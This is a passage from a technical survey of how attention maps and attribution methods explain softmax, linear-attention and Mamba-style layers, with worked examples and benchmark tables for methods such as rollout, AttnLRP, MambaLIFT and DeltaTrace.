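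The layers before the reader seem to play a similar role across architectures. Zeng and colleagues replaced the relevant Mamba-2 layers in the larger Granite with Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% when they removed the layers and 14% when they substituted a linear transformation applied to each token separately. The reverse replacement worked much less well, raising accuracy from 35% to 46%. The intact model scored 75% when cut off after layer 19 to prevent later layers from helping.

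Looking up one-word entries in a synthetic dictionary is far simpler than most retrieval in practice, and even here the arrangement becomes harder to trace as models grow. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block of linear layers can redirect the answer. Five blocks guide four different softmax layers. Removing all five leaves accuracy at 100%, but transplanting them together redirects 98% of answers.

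## Tests on tasks whose relevant tokens are known

Zeng and colleagues could call their reader's weight of 0.83 correct because they had written the dictionary and knew which entry held the answer. Ordinary text doesn't come with its relevant tokens labelled, so several groups have built tasks whose rules fix the relevant token in advance. They can then mark an attention map right or wrong and compare the result with the model's accuracy.

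### Bracket languages

In a bracket language, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. After "[()", the only closing bracket allowed is "]". A conventional program would keep a stack of open brackets and check the top one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that put their weight on the last unmatched bracket, which looks like checking the top of the stack.

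Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can solve the task without such a head. They analysed two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Take a text and insert the same matched pair β times. The correct closing bracket stays the same, but the sum in the second layer changes from v to v + βs, where s is what one pair contributes. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum to a fixed length:

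(v + βs) / ‖v + βs‖

If s is not zero, this approaches s/‖s‖ as β grows. The information about the unmatched bracket is in v, so it disappears. A model that is right at every length must therefore have s = 0, so the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel.

Equal weights satisfy this *balance condition* if matching brackets have opposite values, so the bracket that matters doesn't need a large weight. In "[()", let the values be a, b and −b. With weights of ⅓ each, the output is (a + b − b)/3 = a/3, which identifies "[" even though the map is flat. Wen and colleagues proved that a model with uniform attention and a start token can generate the language at any length, and their trained versions were over 99% accurate. The construction doesn't depend on softmax, since a linear layer with a constant feature map computes the same average.

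To see what ordinary training produces, they trained two-layer models with one head per layer on texts of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their maps didn't show the stack pattern. The researchers then compared the second-layer maps of 40 models that differed only in their random starting values, adding up the squared differences between cells:

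| Models compared | Average difference between two maps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random maps, for comparison | 2.85 |

The third row limits the result, because training produced nearly the same map each time even though many maps would solve the task there too. Most of the variation in the ordinary models therefore seems to come from differences in what the first layer passes on.

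The balance condition was a better indicator of how well a model had learned the rule. On texts of 400 to 500 brackets, models that violated the condition more were less accurate. Penalizing models during training for changing their predictions when extra matched brackets were added to the start of a text reduced the violations and improved accuracy. An attention map can't show these violations, because they depend on the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

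### Accurate models that focus on the wrong segment

Matched brackets arguably do matter, since a model has to work out that they match. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) removes this ambiguity with a *selective-dependence classification* task. Each input has several segments, and the label depends on only one of them, the foreground. The training data contain the label but not the position of the foreground.

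The model consists of a focus network and a classifier. The focus network scores each segment, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the classifier receives the weighted sum of the segments. The map is right if the foreground segment has the highest score.

With 200 training examples of nine segments each, they produced three models that reached 100% accuracy but ranked the foreground first only about 70% of the time. The causes differed:

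- The focus network scored one of three foreground classes below the background. The weighted sum for that class still looked different from the others, so the classifier could recognise it.
- No focus network of the permitted type could separate foreground from background, but the classifier made up for its errors.
- The classifier was powerful enough to read the label from a nearly plain average, and it learned to do so before the focus network had learned where to look.

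The researchers then arranged nine small photographs in each input. One, the foreground, showed a car, plane or bird, and the others showed objects from seven other classes. They tried several ways of turning scores into weights. *Sparsemax* sets small weights to exactly zero, and *spherical softmax* squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares. They also had the model average either the photographs or the vectors from the focus network's last hidden layer. "Focus" is the percentage of inputs in which the foreground ranked first.

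| Weights | Accuracy, photographs averaged | Focus | Accuracy, hidden vectors averaged | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Softmax with a penalty on spread-out weights | 94.8 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |

In the first row, the model must have given the right answer with the wrong focus on at least 15% of inputs. Sparsemax helped only when the model averaged photographs. On artificial data points, it was no better than softmax (77.1% against 77.8%).

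Spherical softmax uses the square of a dot product, which has a finite feature map, so a linear attention layer could compute its weights without a grid. Its high focus scores show that such weights can be concentrated on the right segment, but it scored only 71.8% on the artificial data.

Pandey and colleagues also noticed that when an accurate model had the wrong focus, its weights were usually spread over several segments. A flat row is therefore a reason to distrust its top-ranked cell, even if the model performs well.

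### One relevant token among many

Those models used a handful of segments. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the number of tokens, L, grows. In their *single-location regression* task, the tokens are random vectors, and the target is the projection of one of them, the relevant token, onto a hidden direction. In one version, the relevant token is the one farthest along a second hidden direction.

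A single attention layer can learn both directions. It scores each token by its projection onto the second direction and uses the token's projection onto the first as the value. Softmax attention can then make the prediction exact at every length, because the top token's weight approaches one as the scores grow.

For linear attention, Duranthon and colleagues use the weights 1 + score, the first two terms of the exponential series. Suppose the layer has learned both directions. Let χⱼ be the score of token j, scaled to have a variance of 1, and write the weights as m(1 + aχⱼ), where the layer can choose m and a. The values are independent of the scores and also have a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is

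1 − 2m(1 + af) + m²L(1 + a²)

where f is the expected size of the largest of L scores. The best choices are a = f and m = 1/L, which leave an error of

1 − (1 + f²)/L

Since f² grows only about as fast as 2 ln L, the error approaches 1, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero.

| Tokens | Expected largest score | Lowest error, linear | Lowest error, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0 |
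| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.99 | 0 |

The linear map nevertheless gives the relevant token the largest positive weight every time, because the weights increase with the score. With 100 tokens, this weight averages 0.073, but the contributions of the other 99 tokens add up to noise about 3.6 times as large as the relevant token's contribution. A test that checks only whether the darkest cell is the relevant token would therefore give this layer a perfect score, even though the layer is nearly useless.

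The relevant token can also be easier to spot. In another version of the task, its score is higher by √ν on average, and the lowest error for linear attention is

L(L − 1) / (L² + ν(L − 1))

With 100 tokens, the error is about 0.50 when ν is 100 and 0.01 when ν is 10,000. Linear attention can therefore find a single token if it stands out enough, but the margin it needs grows with input length. Softmax attention's error falls exponentially with ν.

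Varying input lengths cause a separate problem, because these linear weights have no fixed total. If nothing marks the relevant token, the best prediction is the average of all the values. Softmax achieves this, and when inputs of one, two and three tokens are equally common, its error is 0.39, compared with 0.50 for linear attention. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this disadvantage, but not the difficulty of finding one token among many. In the researchers' calculations, a positive feature map with division was unaffected by varying lengths but still fell further behind softmax as the inputs grew.

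The model has one layer and a fixed query, and the linear results assume that the learned directions for scores and values don't mix. The paper supports this assumption with simulations of training. It also points to a comparison of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, in which alternatives to softmax did about as well on general language tests but consistently worse on retrieval.

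### Linear attention as a step of gradient descent

Linear attention does much better when the answer depends on many tokens. Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a target yᵢ, followed by a new input x. The same unknown linear rule, y = Wx, produces every target, and the model must predict the target for x.

One way to estimate W is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The average squared error is

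(1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and its gradient is (1/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ. Starting from W = 0, a step of size η gives

W₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

Applying this estimate to the new input gives the prediction

W₁x = (η/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ · x) yᵢ

This is plain linear attention with xᵢ as the key, x as the query and yᵢ as the value, followed by multiplication by η/N. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the full weight matrices. The construction also works with a nonzero starting guess W₀, if the value is the remaining error, yᵢ − W₀xᵢ, and the layer adds the result to W₀x.

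Each example's share of the prediction is therefore its score times its target, multiplied by η/N. Take the rule y = 2x₁ − x₂, three examples, the new input (1, 1) and η = 3:

| Example | Target | Score with (1, 1) | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The shares add up to 1, the correct answer. The third example has the largest score but adds nothing, because its target is zero. Removing an example from the prompt changes the prediction by exactly its share in the table, because η/N is part of the trained weights. In softmax attention, removing an example would also change the weights of all the others.

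Trained layers closely match this construction. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts of ten examples with ten-entry inputs, and its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. They corrected for scale, because the scale of a plain linear head's scores is arbitrary, and the learned matrices then matched the constructed ones so well that averaging the two left the error unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for a single linear layer and random regression data of this kind, one such step minimises the training loss.

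The scores are harder to interpret with more layers. Five trained layers had a lower error than five plain gradient steps and matched a variant in which each layer also transforms each input using all the others in the prompt. After the first layer, a column therefore no longer represents a single example.

A related identity connects predictions to training data instead of a prompt. Gradient descent builds a linear layer's weights by adding products of inputs and error signals, so a trained layer's output also contains a sum of error signals, each weighted by the dot product of its training input and the current input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this identity to visualise how much individual training examples contribute to a prediction.

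### Learning to copy

The construction assumes that each input and its target share one token. When von Oswald and colleagues put the input and target in separate tokens, a two-layer model first had to copy each target to the position of its input. They couldn't train the model with linear attention in the first layer, so they had to use softmax there.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied copying by itself. Every position must output the token before it, so the correct map is a single stripe beside the diagonal. They trained one-layer models on different amounts of data:

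| Training sequences | Linear map | Softmax map |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Contributes nothing | Uniform |
| 100 | Uniform | Uniform |
| About 300 | Stripe begins to appear | Stripe begins to appear, with an abrupt drop in loss |
| 800 | Clear stripe | Clear stripe |

The linear layer also learned the right pattern, but gradually, whereas softmax attention changes abruptly from one pattern to the other. A faint stripe on a flat background may therefore come from a linear layer that has only partly learned to copy.

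### Long prompts that make softmax attention linear

The regression result may seem irrelevant to softmax layers, but under certain conditions softmax attention approaches linear attention as the prompt grows. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, start from a fact about normal distributions. Suppose each token is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is ux. Softmax multiplies the density of x, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2), by exp(ux):

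exp(−x²/2) exp(ux) = exp(u²/2) exp(−(x − u)²/2)

The result is the same bell curve centred on u, so the softmax average of the tokens is u. Linear attention averages ux · x, and the average of x² is 1, so it also gives u. For vectors with mean zero and covariance Γ, both kinds of attention give VΓKᵀQz, where z is the query token's vector and Q, K and V are the weight matrices.

The agreement is exact only for an infinite prompt of independent, normally distributed tokens with mean zero. Boursier and Boyer bound how far a finite prompt departs from the limit. The bound also covers other distributions without heavy tails, though their limit needn't be linear. They also prove that a softmax layer trained on the regression task approaches the best possible error as prompts get longer, if training starts from suitable small weights. In their experiments with five-entry inputs, linear attention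 had lower error than softmax at every prompt length, but the gap narrowed as prompts grew.

Even when the outputs agree, the maps do not. For u = 1, the weights in a very long prompt of L tokens are:

| Token | Softmax weight × L | Linear weight × L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.48 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | −1 |

Both layers return 1, even though their individual weights differ in size and even in sign. The theorem is therefore a reason to study linear attention when analysing what softmax layers learn, but not to substitute a linear attention map for a softmax one.

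The limit is also consistent with the single-location result. The limit holds when the query and key matrices stay fixed while the prompt grows. To isolate one token in a longer prompt, a softmax layer needs larger scores, which delay the approach to the limit.

### How many associations a state can hold

Recall tasks ask a layer to store pairs of keys and values and return the value for a given key. If a plain linear layer has stored n pairs and a query repeats key i, it returns

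Σⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ)vⱼ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ · kᵢ)vⱼ

for keys of length 1. The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference. The interference vanishes for arbitrary values only if every other key is orthogonal to kᵢ. A space with d_k dimensions has room for at most d_k mutually orthogonal keys, so beyond that number some queries must return a mixture. With a feature map, the limit is the number of features. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber described this limit in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). In their test with 64-entry keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while softmax attention had trouble only above 500.

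The amount of interference also has a lower bound. The n × n table of dot products between the keys has rank at most d_k, and its diagonal adds up to n. It follows that its squared entries add up to at least n²/d_k. If the values are unrelated vectors of length 1, the average squared length of the interference is therefore at least

n/d_k − 1

With 128-entry keys, it can be zero for 128 pairs. Whatever keys are chosen, it is at least the squared length of the correct value for 256 pairs, and at least 6.8 times that for 1,000 pairs.

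Interference can also produce a wrong answer well within the limit. Suppose a state with four-entry keys holds four pairs. The first key, (1, 0, 0, 0), stores "blue". The other three, (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), all store "red". A query equal to the first key scores 1 against that key and 0.6 against each of the others. The map's darkest cell correctly marks the "blue" pair, but the output is blue + 1.8 red.

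| Layer | Weight on "blue" | Total weight on "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 1 | 1.8 |
| Softmax | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Softmax, query ten times as long | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Delta rule, "blue" written first | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| Delta rule, "blue" written last | 1 | 0 |

Softmax attention makes the same mistake here unless the query is long enough.

Schlag and colleagues proposed the delta rule as a remedy, but in this example it helps only if "blue" comes last (with β = 1). If "blue" comes first, each later write disturbs it, and the answer is even more clearly "red".

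### When a linear score identifies the token used

A linear score directly gives a token's share of the output in the regression task because the score is the actual weight, each column still represents one example, and the table includes the targets. Without these conditions, it is better to calculate the share from the effective weight and the value. If o is the layer's output and αⱼ the effective weight of token j, its share is

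αⱼ(vⱼ · o) / ‖o‖²

The shares add up to one, with or without softmax. Unlike the length of a contribution, they take its direction into account.

In the colour example, let "blue" and "red" be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Under plain linear attention, "blue" has the largest weight, but its share is 24%, less than the 25% of each "red". In the bracket example, let a and b be perpendicular. The unmatched "[" then has a share of 100% and the matched brackets have none, although all three have the same weight.

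A raw linear score is most reliable when the relevant keys barely overlap with the others, or when the task requires adding up evidence from many tokens. It is least reliable when one token must stand out in a long text, because many small contributions can together outweigh the correct one. Even an exact share describes only one layer's output. The matched brackets have a share of zero, but deleting only one of them would change the output because its partner's contribution would no longer be cancelled.

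## Attribution methods scored by deletion and evidence recovery

*Attribution methods* score each input token to estimate its effect on the model's final output, which can differ from the token's share of one layer's output. Some use only attention weights, while others also account for the values, gates and later layers. Outside synthetic tasks, nobody knows the right scores in advance, so researchers compare the methods with two indirect tests.

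### Deleting tokens in ranked order

A deletion test masks the input tokens step by step, starting with those that the attribution ranks highest. After each step, it records how strongly the model still supports its original output. Suppose an input has three tokens, and we scale the support so that it runs from 1 for the full input to 0 for an input with no tokens left:

| Order of masking | Full input | One masked | Two masked | All masked | Area under the curve |
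|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Least important first | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |

A good ranking gives a small area in the first order and a large area in the second. Some studies report both areas, and others report the difference between them.

The masked inputs are unlike the training data. Image studies often paint patches black or in an average colour, and *DeltaTrace* replaces words with the marker that normally ends a text. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the model has lost information. Ali and colleagues suspected this when their Mamba image model tended to lose more accuracy than a transformer in both orders of masking. They suggested blurring the patches instead of blacking them out.

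The choice of replacement can also determine which method scores higher. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, compared their method with the older MambaLRP on 1,000 photographs and two sizes of the same model. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, their method scored significantly higher on both sizes. When they blurred the pixels instead, they could show only that it was not meaningfully worse on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger one.

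Redundant evidence can also make deletion scores misleading. If two sentences both state the answer, masking one of them may not change the model's output, so the deletion curve can start flat even when the ranking is correct.

### Recovering planted evidence

The other test, evidence recovery, doesn't delete any of the input. Researchers use a text in which they know which tokens are the evidence, often because they planted them, and measure what fraction of those tokens the attribution method ranks near the top. If the evidence takes up 20 tokens of a 1,000-token text and 15 of them are among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, recall is 75% at a budget of 10% of the tokens.

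Evidence recovery avoids unnatural inputs but assumes the model used the evidence people marked. A model may have learned the answer in training, or may depend on words in the question that nobody marked. For images, the usual version compares the heat map with the object's outline, which mostly tests plausibility.

### From raw attention to relevance propagation

*Raw attention* is the simplest attribution method. It takes the attention matrix row for the position that produces the output, such as an image classifier's summary token, and averages it over heads and often over layers.

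*Rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows the weights through several layers. It adds the identity matrix I to each map to represent the residual connection, halves the result and multiplies the layers together:

Rollout = M_L M_{L−1} … M₁, with M_l = (A_l + I)/2

where A_l is the map of layer l, averaged over its heads. Suppose two layers both have the map of the three-token example. Raw attention gives the third position's row as 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04, while rollout gives 0.35, 0.38 and 0.27. The third token gains because the residual connection counts for half of every layer, however much it really carries.

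*Attention flow*, from the same work, treats the weights as capacities. A route through links with weights 0.5 and 0.4 adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to rollout, but in attention flow it can carry 0.4, the smaller of the two weights. The benchmark scores below don't cover attention flow.

*Gradient-weighted attention* multiplies each weight by the rate at which the answer's score g would change with that weight, as Eggen and colleagues do. This brings in the values, because a head's output is yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ and therefore

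∂g/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂g/∂yᵢ) · vⱼ

The factor ∂g/∂yᵢ reflects everything the later layers do with the head's output, but only for small changes to that output. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) describes several methods that weight each layer's map in this way and then combine the layers as rollout does.

*Relevance propagation* starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

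Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ its weight. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received contributions of 3 and −1, its inputs get relevances of 3 and −1.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that with attention, the relevances no longer add up to the output, because the attention weights depend on the input. Some methods avoid this problem by treating the weights as constants and passing relevance only to the values. A later method, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

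| Method | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | The weights the layers used | Values, residual connections, later layers |
| Rollout and attention flow | Routes through several layers, with a fixed share for the residual connection | Values, feed-forward networks, which answer the model gave |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Values and later layers, for small changes | How queries and keys produced the weights |
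| Relevance propagation with fixed attention | Every layer's contributions, including those of feed-forward networks | How queries and keys produced the weights |
| AttnLRP | Relevance for queries and keys | The effect of replacing a token |

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

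### Scores on softmax image classifiers

*Playing the Network Backward* tested many of these methods on ViT-B/16, an image classifier with softmax attention, using 565 photographs. The deletion score below covers the first 20% of pixels, and lower is better. The other column gives the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's outline.

| Method | Deletion score | Share inside the outline |
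|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.08 | 0.411 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 7.62 | 0.533 |
| Gradient-weighted attention with relevance in place of the weights | 7.60 | 0.615 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.644 |
| The paper's own method | 7.48 | 0.711 |

AttnLRP is well ahead of both attention-based methods on deletion. The paper's own method, a form of relevance propagation with fixed attention, is the best at staying inside the outline but only slightly better than gradient-weighted attention on deletion. Every method with adjustable settings used those that best matched the outlines on other photographs. With settings chosen for deletion instead, the paper's method improved to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP.

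Scoring details can affect a method's result as much as its attributions do. One test in the paper checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. KernelSHAP gives whole blocks of pixels the same score, and a block counted as a hit if any of its pixels lay on the object, so KernelSHAP passed on 96% of images. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the highest-scoring block, KernelSHAP lost its lead over the other methods.

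Ayyar and colleagues defend a method that uses only the attention weights. They run rollout separately for each head instead of averaging the heads first, keep only the cells that exceed the head's average by a set number of standard deviations, and combine what is left. On photographs of Mexican buildings, their method's area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.323, compared with 0.345 for ordinary rollout and 0.315 for AttnLRP. Weighting the maps by gradients before filtering gave the best result, 0.282.

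This is the closest that weights alone come to AttnLRP without any training, but it is weak evidence. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.19 across images, and the classifier has only four classes. AttnLRP's result was also unusual on the reverse test, which adds the important pixels first. It scored 0.552 with a standard deviation of 0.445, while every other method scored at least 0.82 with a standard deviation of at most 0.09, so the comparison may understate AttnLRP's performance.

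### Raw attention, rollout and attribution in Mamba

Ali and colleagues adapted three of these methods to the effective maps of Vision Mamba. Their rollout averages each layer's map over channels and adds the identity matrix. Adding the identity gives attention and the residual connection equal shares when the weights come from softmax, but with effective weights the shares depend on how large the weights are.

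The class-specific method, Mamba-Attribution, multiplies the average map by the average gradient at the layer's output and keeps the positive products. Averaging across channels before multiplying can lose information. For example, if one channel has a weight and gradient of 1, and another has a weight and gradient of −1, each product is 1, so both channels support the answer. But the average weight and average gradient are both 0, so their product is 0 too.

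Wolf and colleagues repeated the tests with maps that also include Mamba's gate, convolution and activation. In the table, "Recurrence" is Ali and colleagues' map and "full layer" is Wolf and colleagues'. The masking columns give the area under the accuracy curve as 10% to 90% of the pixels are masked. The last three columns compare the heat maps with object outlines. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except in the first results column.

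| Method | Model and map | Most relevant masked first | Least relevant masked first | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 59.7 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Raw attention | Mamba, recurrence | 17.3 | 34.0 | 67.6 | 74.9 | 45.1 |
| Raw attention | Mamba, full layer | 13.3 | 47.7 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 66.8 | 80.3 | 47.9 |
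| Rollout | Mamba, recurrence | 18.8 | 41.9 | 71.0 | 80.8 | 51.5 |
| Rollout | Mamba, full layer | 12.8 | 50.0 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 58.5 |
| Class-specific | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 60.6 |
| Class-specific | Mamba, recurrence | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| Class-specific | Mamba, full layer | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 62.5 |

Ali and colleagues warn against using such figures to conclude that one model is more explainable than another. But the two Mamba maps describe the same kind of model, and the full-layer map scores better in every column with every method. On raw attention, it improves greatly in the masking tests, while pixel accuracy hardly changes (67.6% and 67.7%). Testing the maps only against outlines could therefore have missed most of the benefit of including the gate and convolution.

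Wolf and colleagues also tested attributions for Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions. With the fuller map, the score for adding relevant tokens first was about 2% better in both models, and the error from removing irrelevant tokens first was 10% and 13% lower.

### Relevance methods for Mamba

MambaLRP and LaTIM are further methods for Mamba, and neither starts from the effective maps of Ali and colleagues. According to Kakati and Puhan, MambaLRP propagates relevance through the recurrence but treats the step size and the vectors that act as query and key as constants. Treating these as constants resembles holding attention fixed in a transformer. LaTIM breaks Mamba's representations down into interactions between pairs of tokens, which it presents as maps. Kakati and Puhan don't include LaTIM in their tests.

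Their own method, MambaLIFT, from November 2026, explains a difference between two runs. It compares the score for a class on the actual image with the score on a reference image, such as random noise, and divides the difference among the pixels. The central problem is how to share out the effect when several factors of a product change together. If a rises from 2 to 4 and b from 3 to 5, the product ab rises from 6 to 20. Changing only a would add 6, changing only b would add 4, and the remaining 4 comes from changing both. MambaLIFT splits that 4 equally:

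share of a = 6 + 2 = 8

share of b = 4 + 2 = 6

The term that Mamba writes to its state is the product of the step size, the key and the input. If all three change, each gets a third of the part that depends on all three.

Kakati and Puhan tested two sizes of VMamba, an image model that scans each picture in four directions. They replaced pixels with the average colour. Each score is the area under the deletion curve when the least relevant pixels are replaced first, minus the area when the most relevant are replaced first.

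| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise reference | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the input. MambaLRP and MambaLIFT both do far better, and MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is small by comparison. MambaLIFT is also much slower, taking at least 3.2 seconds per image on VMamba-T, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. The comparison includes no raw effective maps, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on the weights.

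MambaLIFT's shares add up almost exactly to the difference between the two runs, but this doesn't make them unique. Heat maps made with the average colour and with black as the reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11. The shares also don't predict the effect of an intervention. With noise as the reference, the state's memory accounted for 30% of the difference in the class score. But when Kakati and Puhan stopped the state from carrying differences from one step to the next, the class score rose by 29% of the difference instead of falling.

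### DeltaTrace: tracing a finite change

*DeltaTrace*, from October 2026, applies a similar idea to language models and handles both softmax attention and Gated DeltaNet. It takes a fixed response y and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

F(x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The attribution method computes F for the original prompt and for a reference prompt in which the end-of-text marker replaces all the words under study. It then divides the difference, ΔF, among those words. A word with a positive share supports the response, and a word with a negative share opposes it.

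Ordinary gradients can't divide ΔF exactly, because they describe only very small changes. Suppose one step in the network squares its input, and the input is 0 in the reference run and 3 in the original. The output rises by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of 18. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, 9/3 = 3, which gives the correct rise. It passes these slopes backwards through the network to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the input. A word's score is then

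Aᵢ = mᵢ · Δeᵢ

where Δeᵢ is the change in its embedding and mᵢ the slope that arrives there. The scores add up to ΔF.

In a softmax head, the weights P and the values V both change between the runs. DeltaTrace uses their averages over the two runs, P̄ and V̄:

ΔY = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

This is exact and splits the interaction equally. In the earlier example where the third token's key and value both changed, the second entry of the output fell by 0.20. The rule assigns +0.05 to the change in weights and −0.25 to the change in values. It then follows the change in weights back through the softmax. For each weight it uses the logarithmic mean of the values in the two runs,

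ℓⱼ = (p′ⱼ − pⱼ) / (ln p′ⱼ − ln pⱼ)

and obtains the change from the scores z as

Δpⱼ = ℓⱼ (Δzⱼ − Σₘ ℓₘΔzₘ / Σₘ ℓₘ)

A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average, so the formula accounts for competition between tokens. The attribution then continues from the scores to the queries and keys, which a method that holds attention fixed does not reach.

Gated DeltaNet needs more steps, because most parts of its state update are products whose factors all change between the two runs. The first part fades the old state, Tₜ = gₜSₜ₋₁, and one exact way to write its change is

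ΔTₜ = g′ₜ ΔSₜ₋₁ + Sₜ₋₁ Δgₜ

where g′ₜ comes from the original run and the undifferenced Sₜ₋₁ from the reference run. Swapping the runs gives another exact version. DeltaTrace works through the whole sequence with each version and averages the slopes they return for the values, keys, queries and gates.

### DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B

The tests on Qwen3-8B, a language model with softmax attention, cover 1,243 examples in 13 tasks. The retrieval tasks hide key–value sentences among distractors, and in variable tracking the model follows a chain of assignments. The main comparison methods are AttnLRP, Information Flow Routes (IFR) and FlashTrace. IFR traces contributions to the model's internal vectors but leaves out changes in the attention weights. FlashTrace repeatedly traces important parts of a long response back to their sources.

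The paper reports two deletion scores, and lower is better for both. RISE summarises the area under the deletion curve. MAS also penalises a method if the remaining response score doesn't match the share of positive attribution that is left. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The table shows some of the RISE scores, with recall in percent:

| Task | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace |
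|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve four keys | 0.263 | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 39.6 | 47.2 |
| Retrieve eight keys | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Retrieve four values of one key | 0.193 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| Track a variable over six steps | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| HotpotQA (combine facts) | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
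| MATH | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 | | |

The two tests rank the first two rows in opposite order. DeltaTrace finds more of the planted sentences than FlashTrace, but masking the tokens DeltaTrace ranks highest damages the response less. This may be because the response also depends on the words in the question that name the keys, and those words don't count as planted evidence.

AttnLRP scores best on pixel deletion with ViT-B/16, but it has a higher (worse) RISE than IFR on all 13 tasks. Passing relevance through queries and keys therefore doesn't guarantee a better ranking than following contributions with the weights held fixed. On HotpotQA, however, AttnLRP has the highest recall, at 87.5%, though its lead over DeltaTrace amounts to one question out of 48.

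The deletion test masks tokens with the end-of-text marker, as DeltaTrace does in its reference prompt, so part of DeltaTrace's advantage on this test may come from that match. The recall results are more independent because scoring recall involves no masking. DeltaTrace had higher recall than FlashTrace on all 11 tasks with marked evidence.

### DeltaTrace on a hybrid

On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, the paper compares DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on 9 of 13 tasks and the lower MAS on 12. It did worse on RISE in all three tasks with several keys, as it did on Qwen3-8B, and slightly worse in the longest variable-tracking task (0.156 against 0.154 for FlashTrace).

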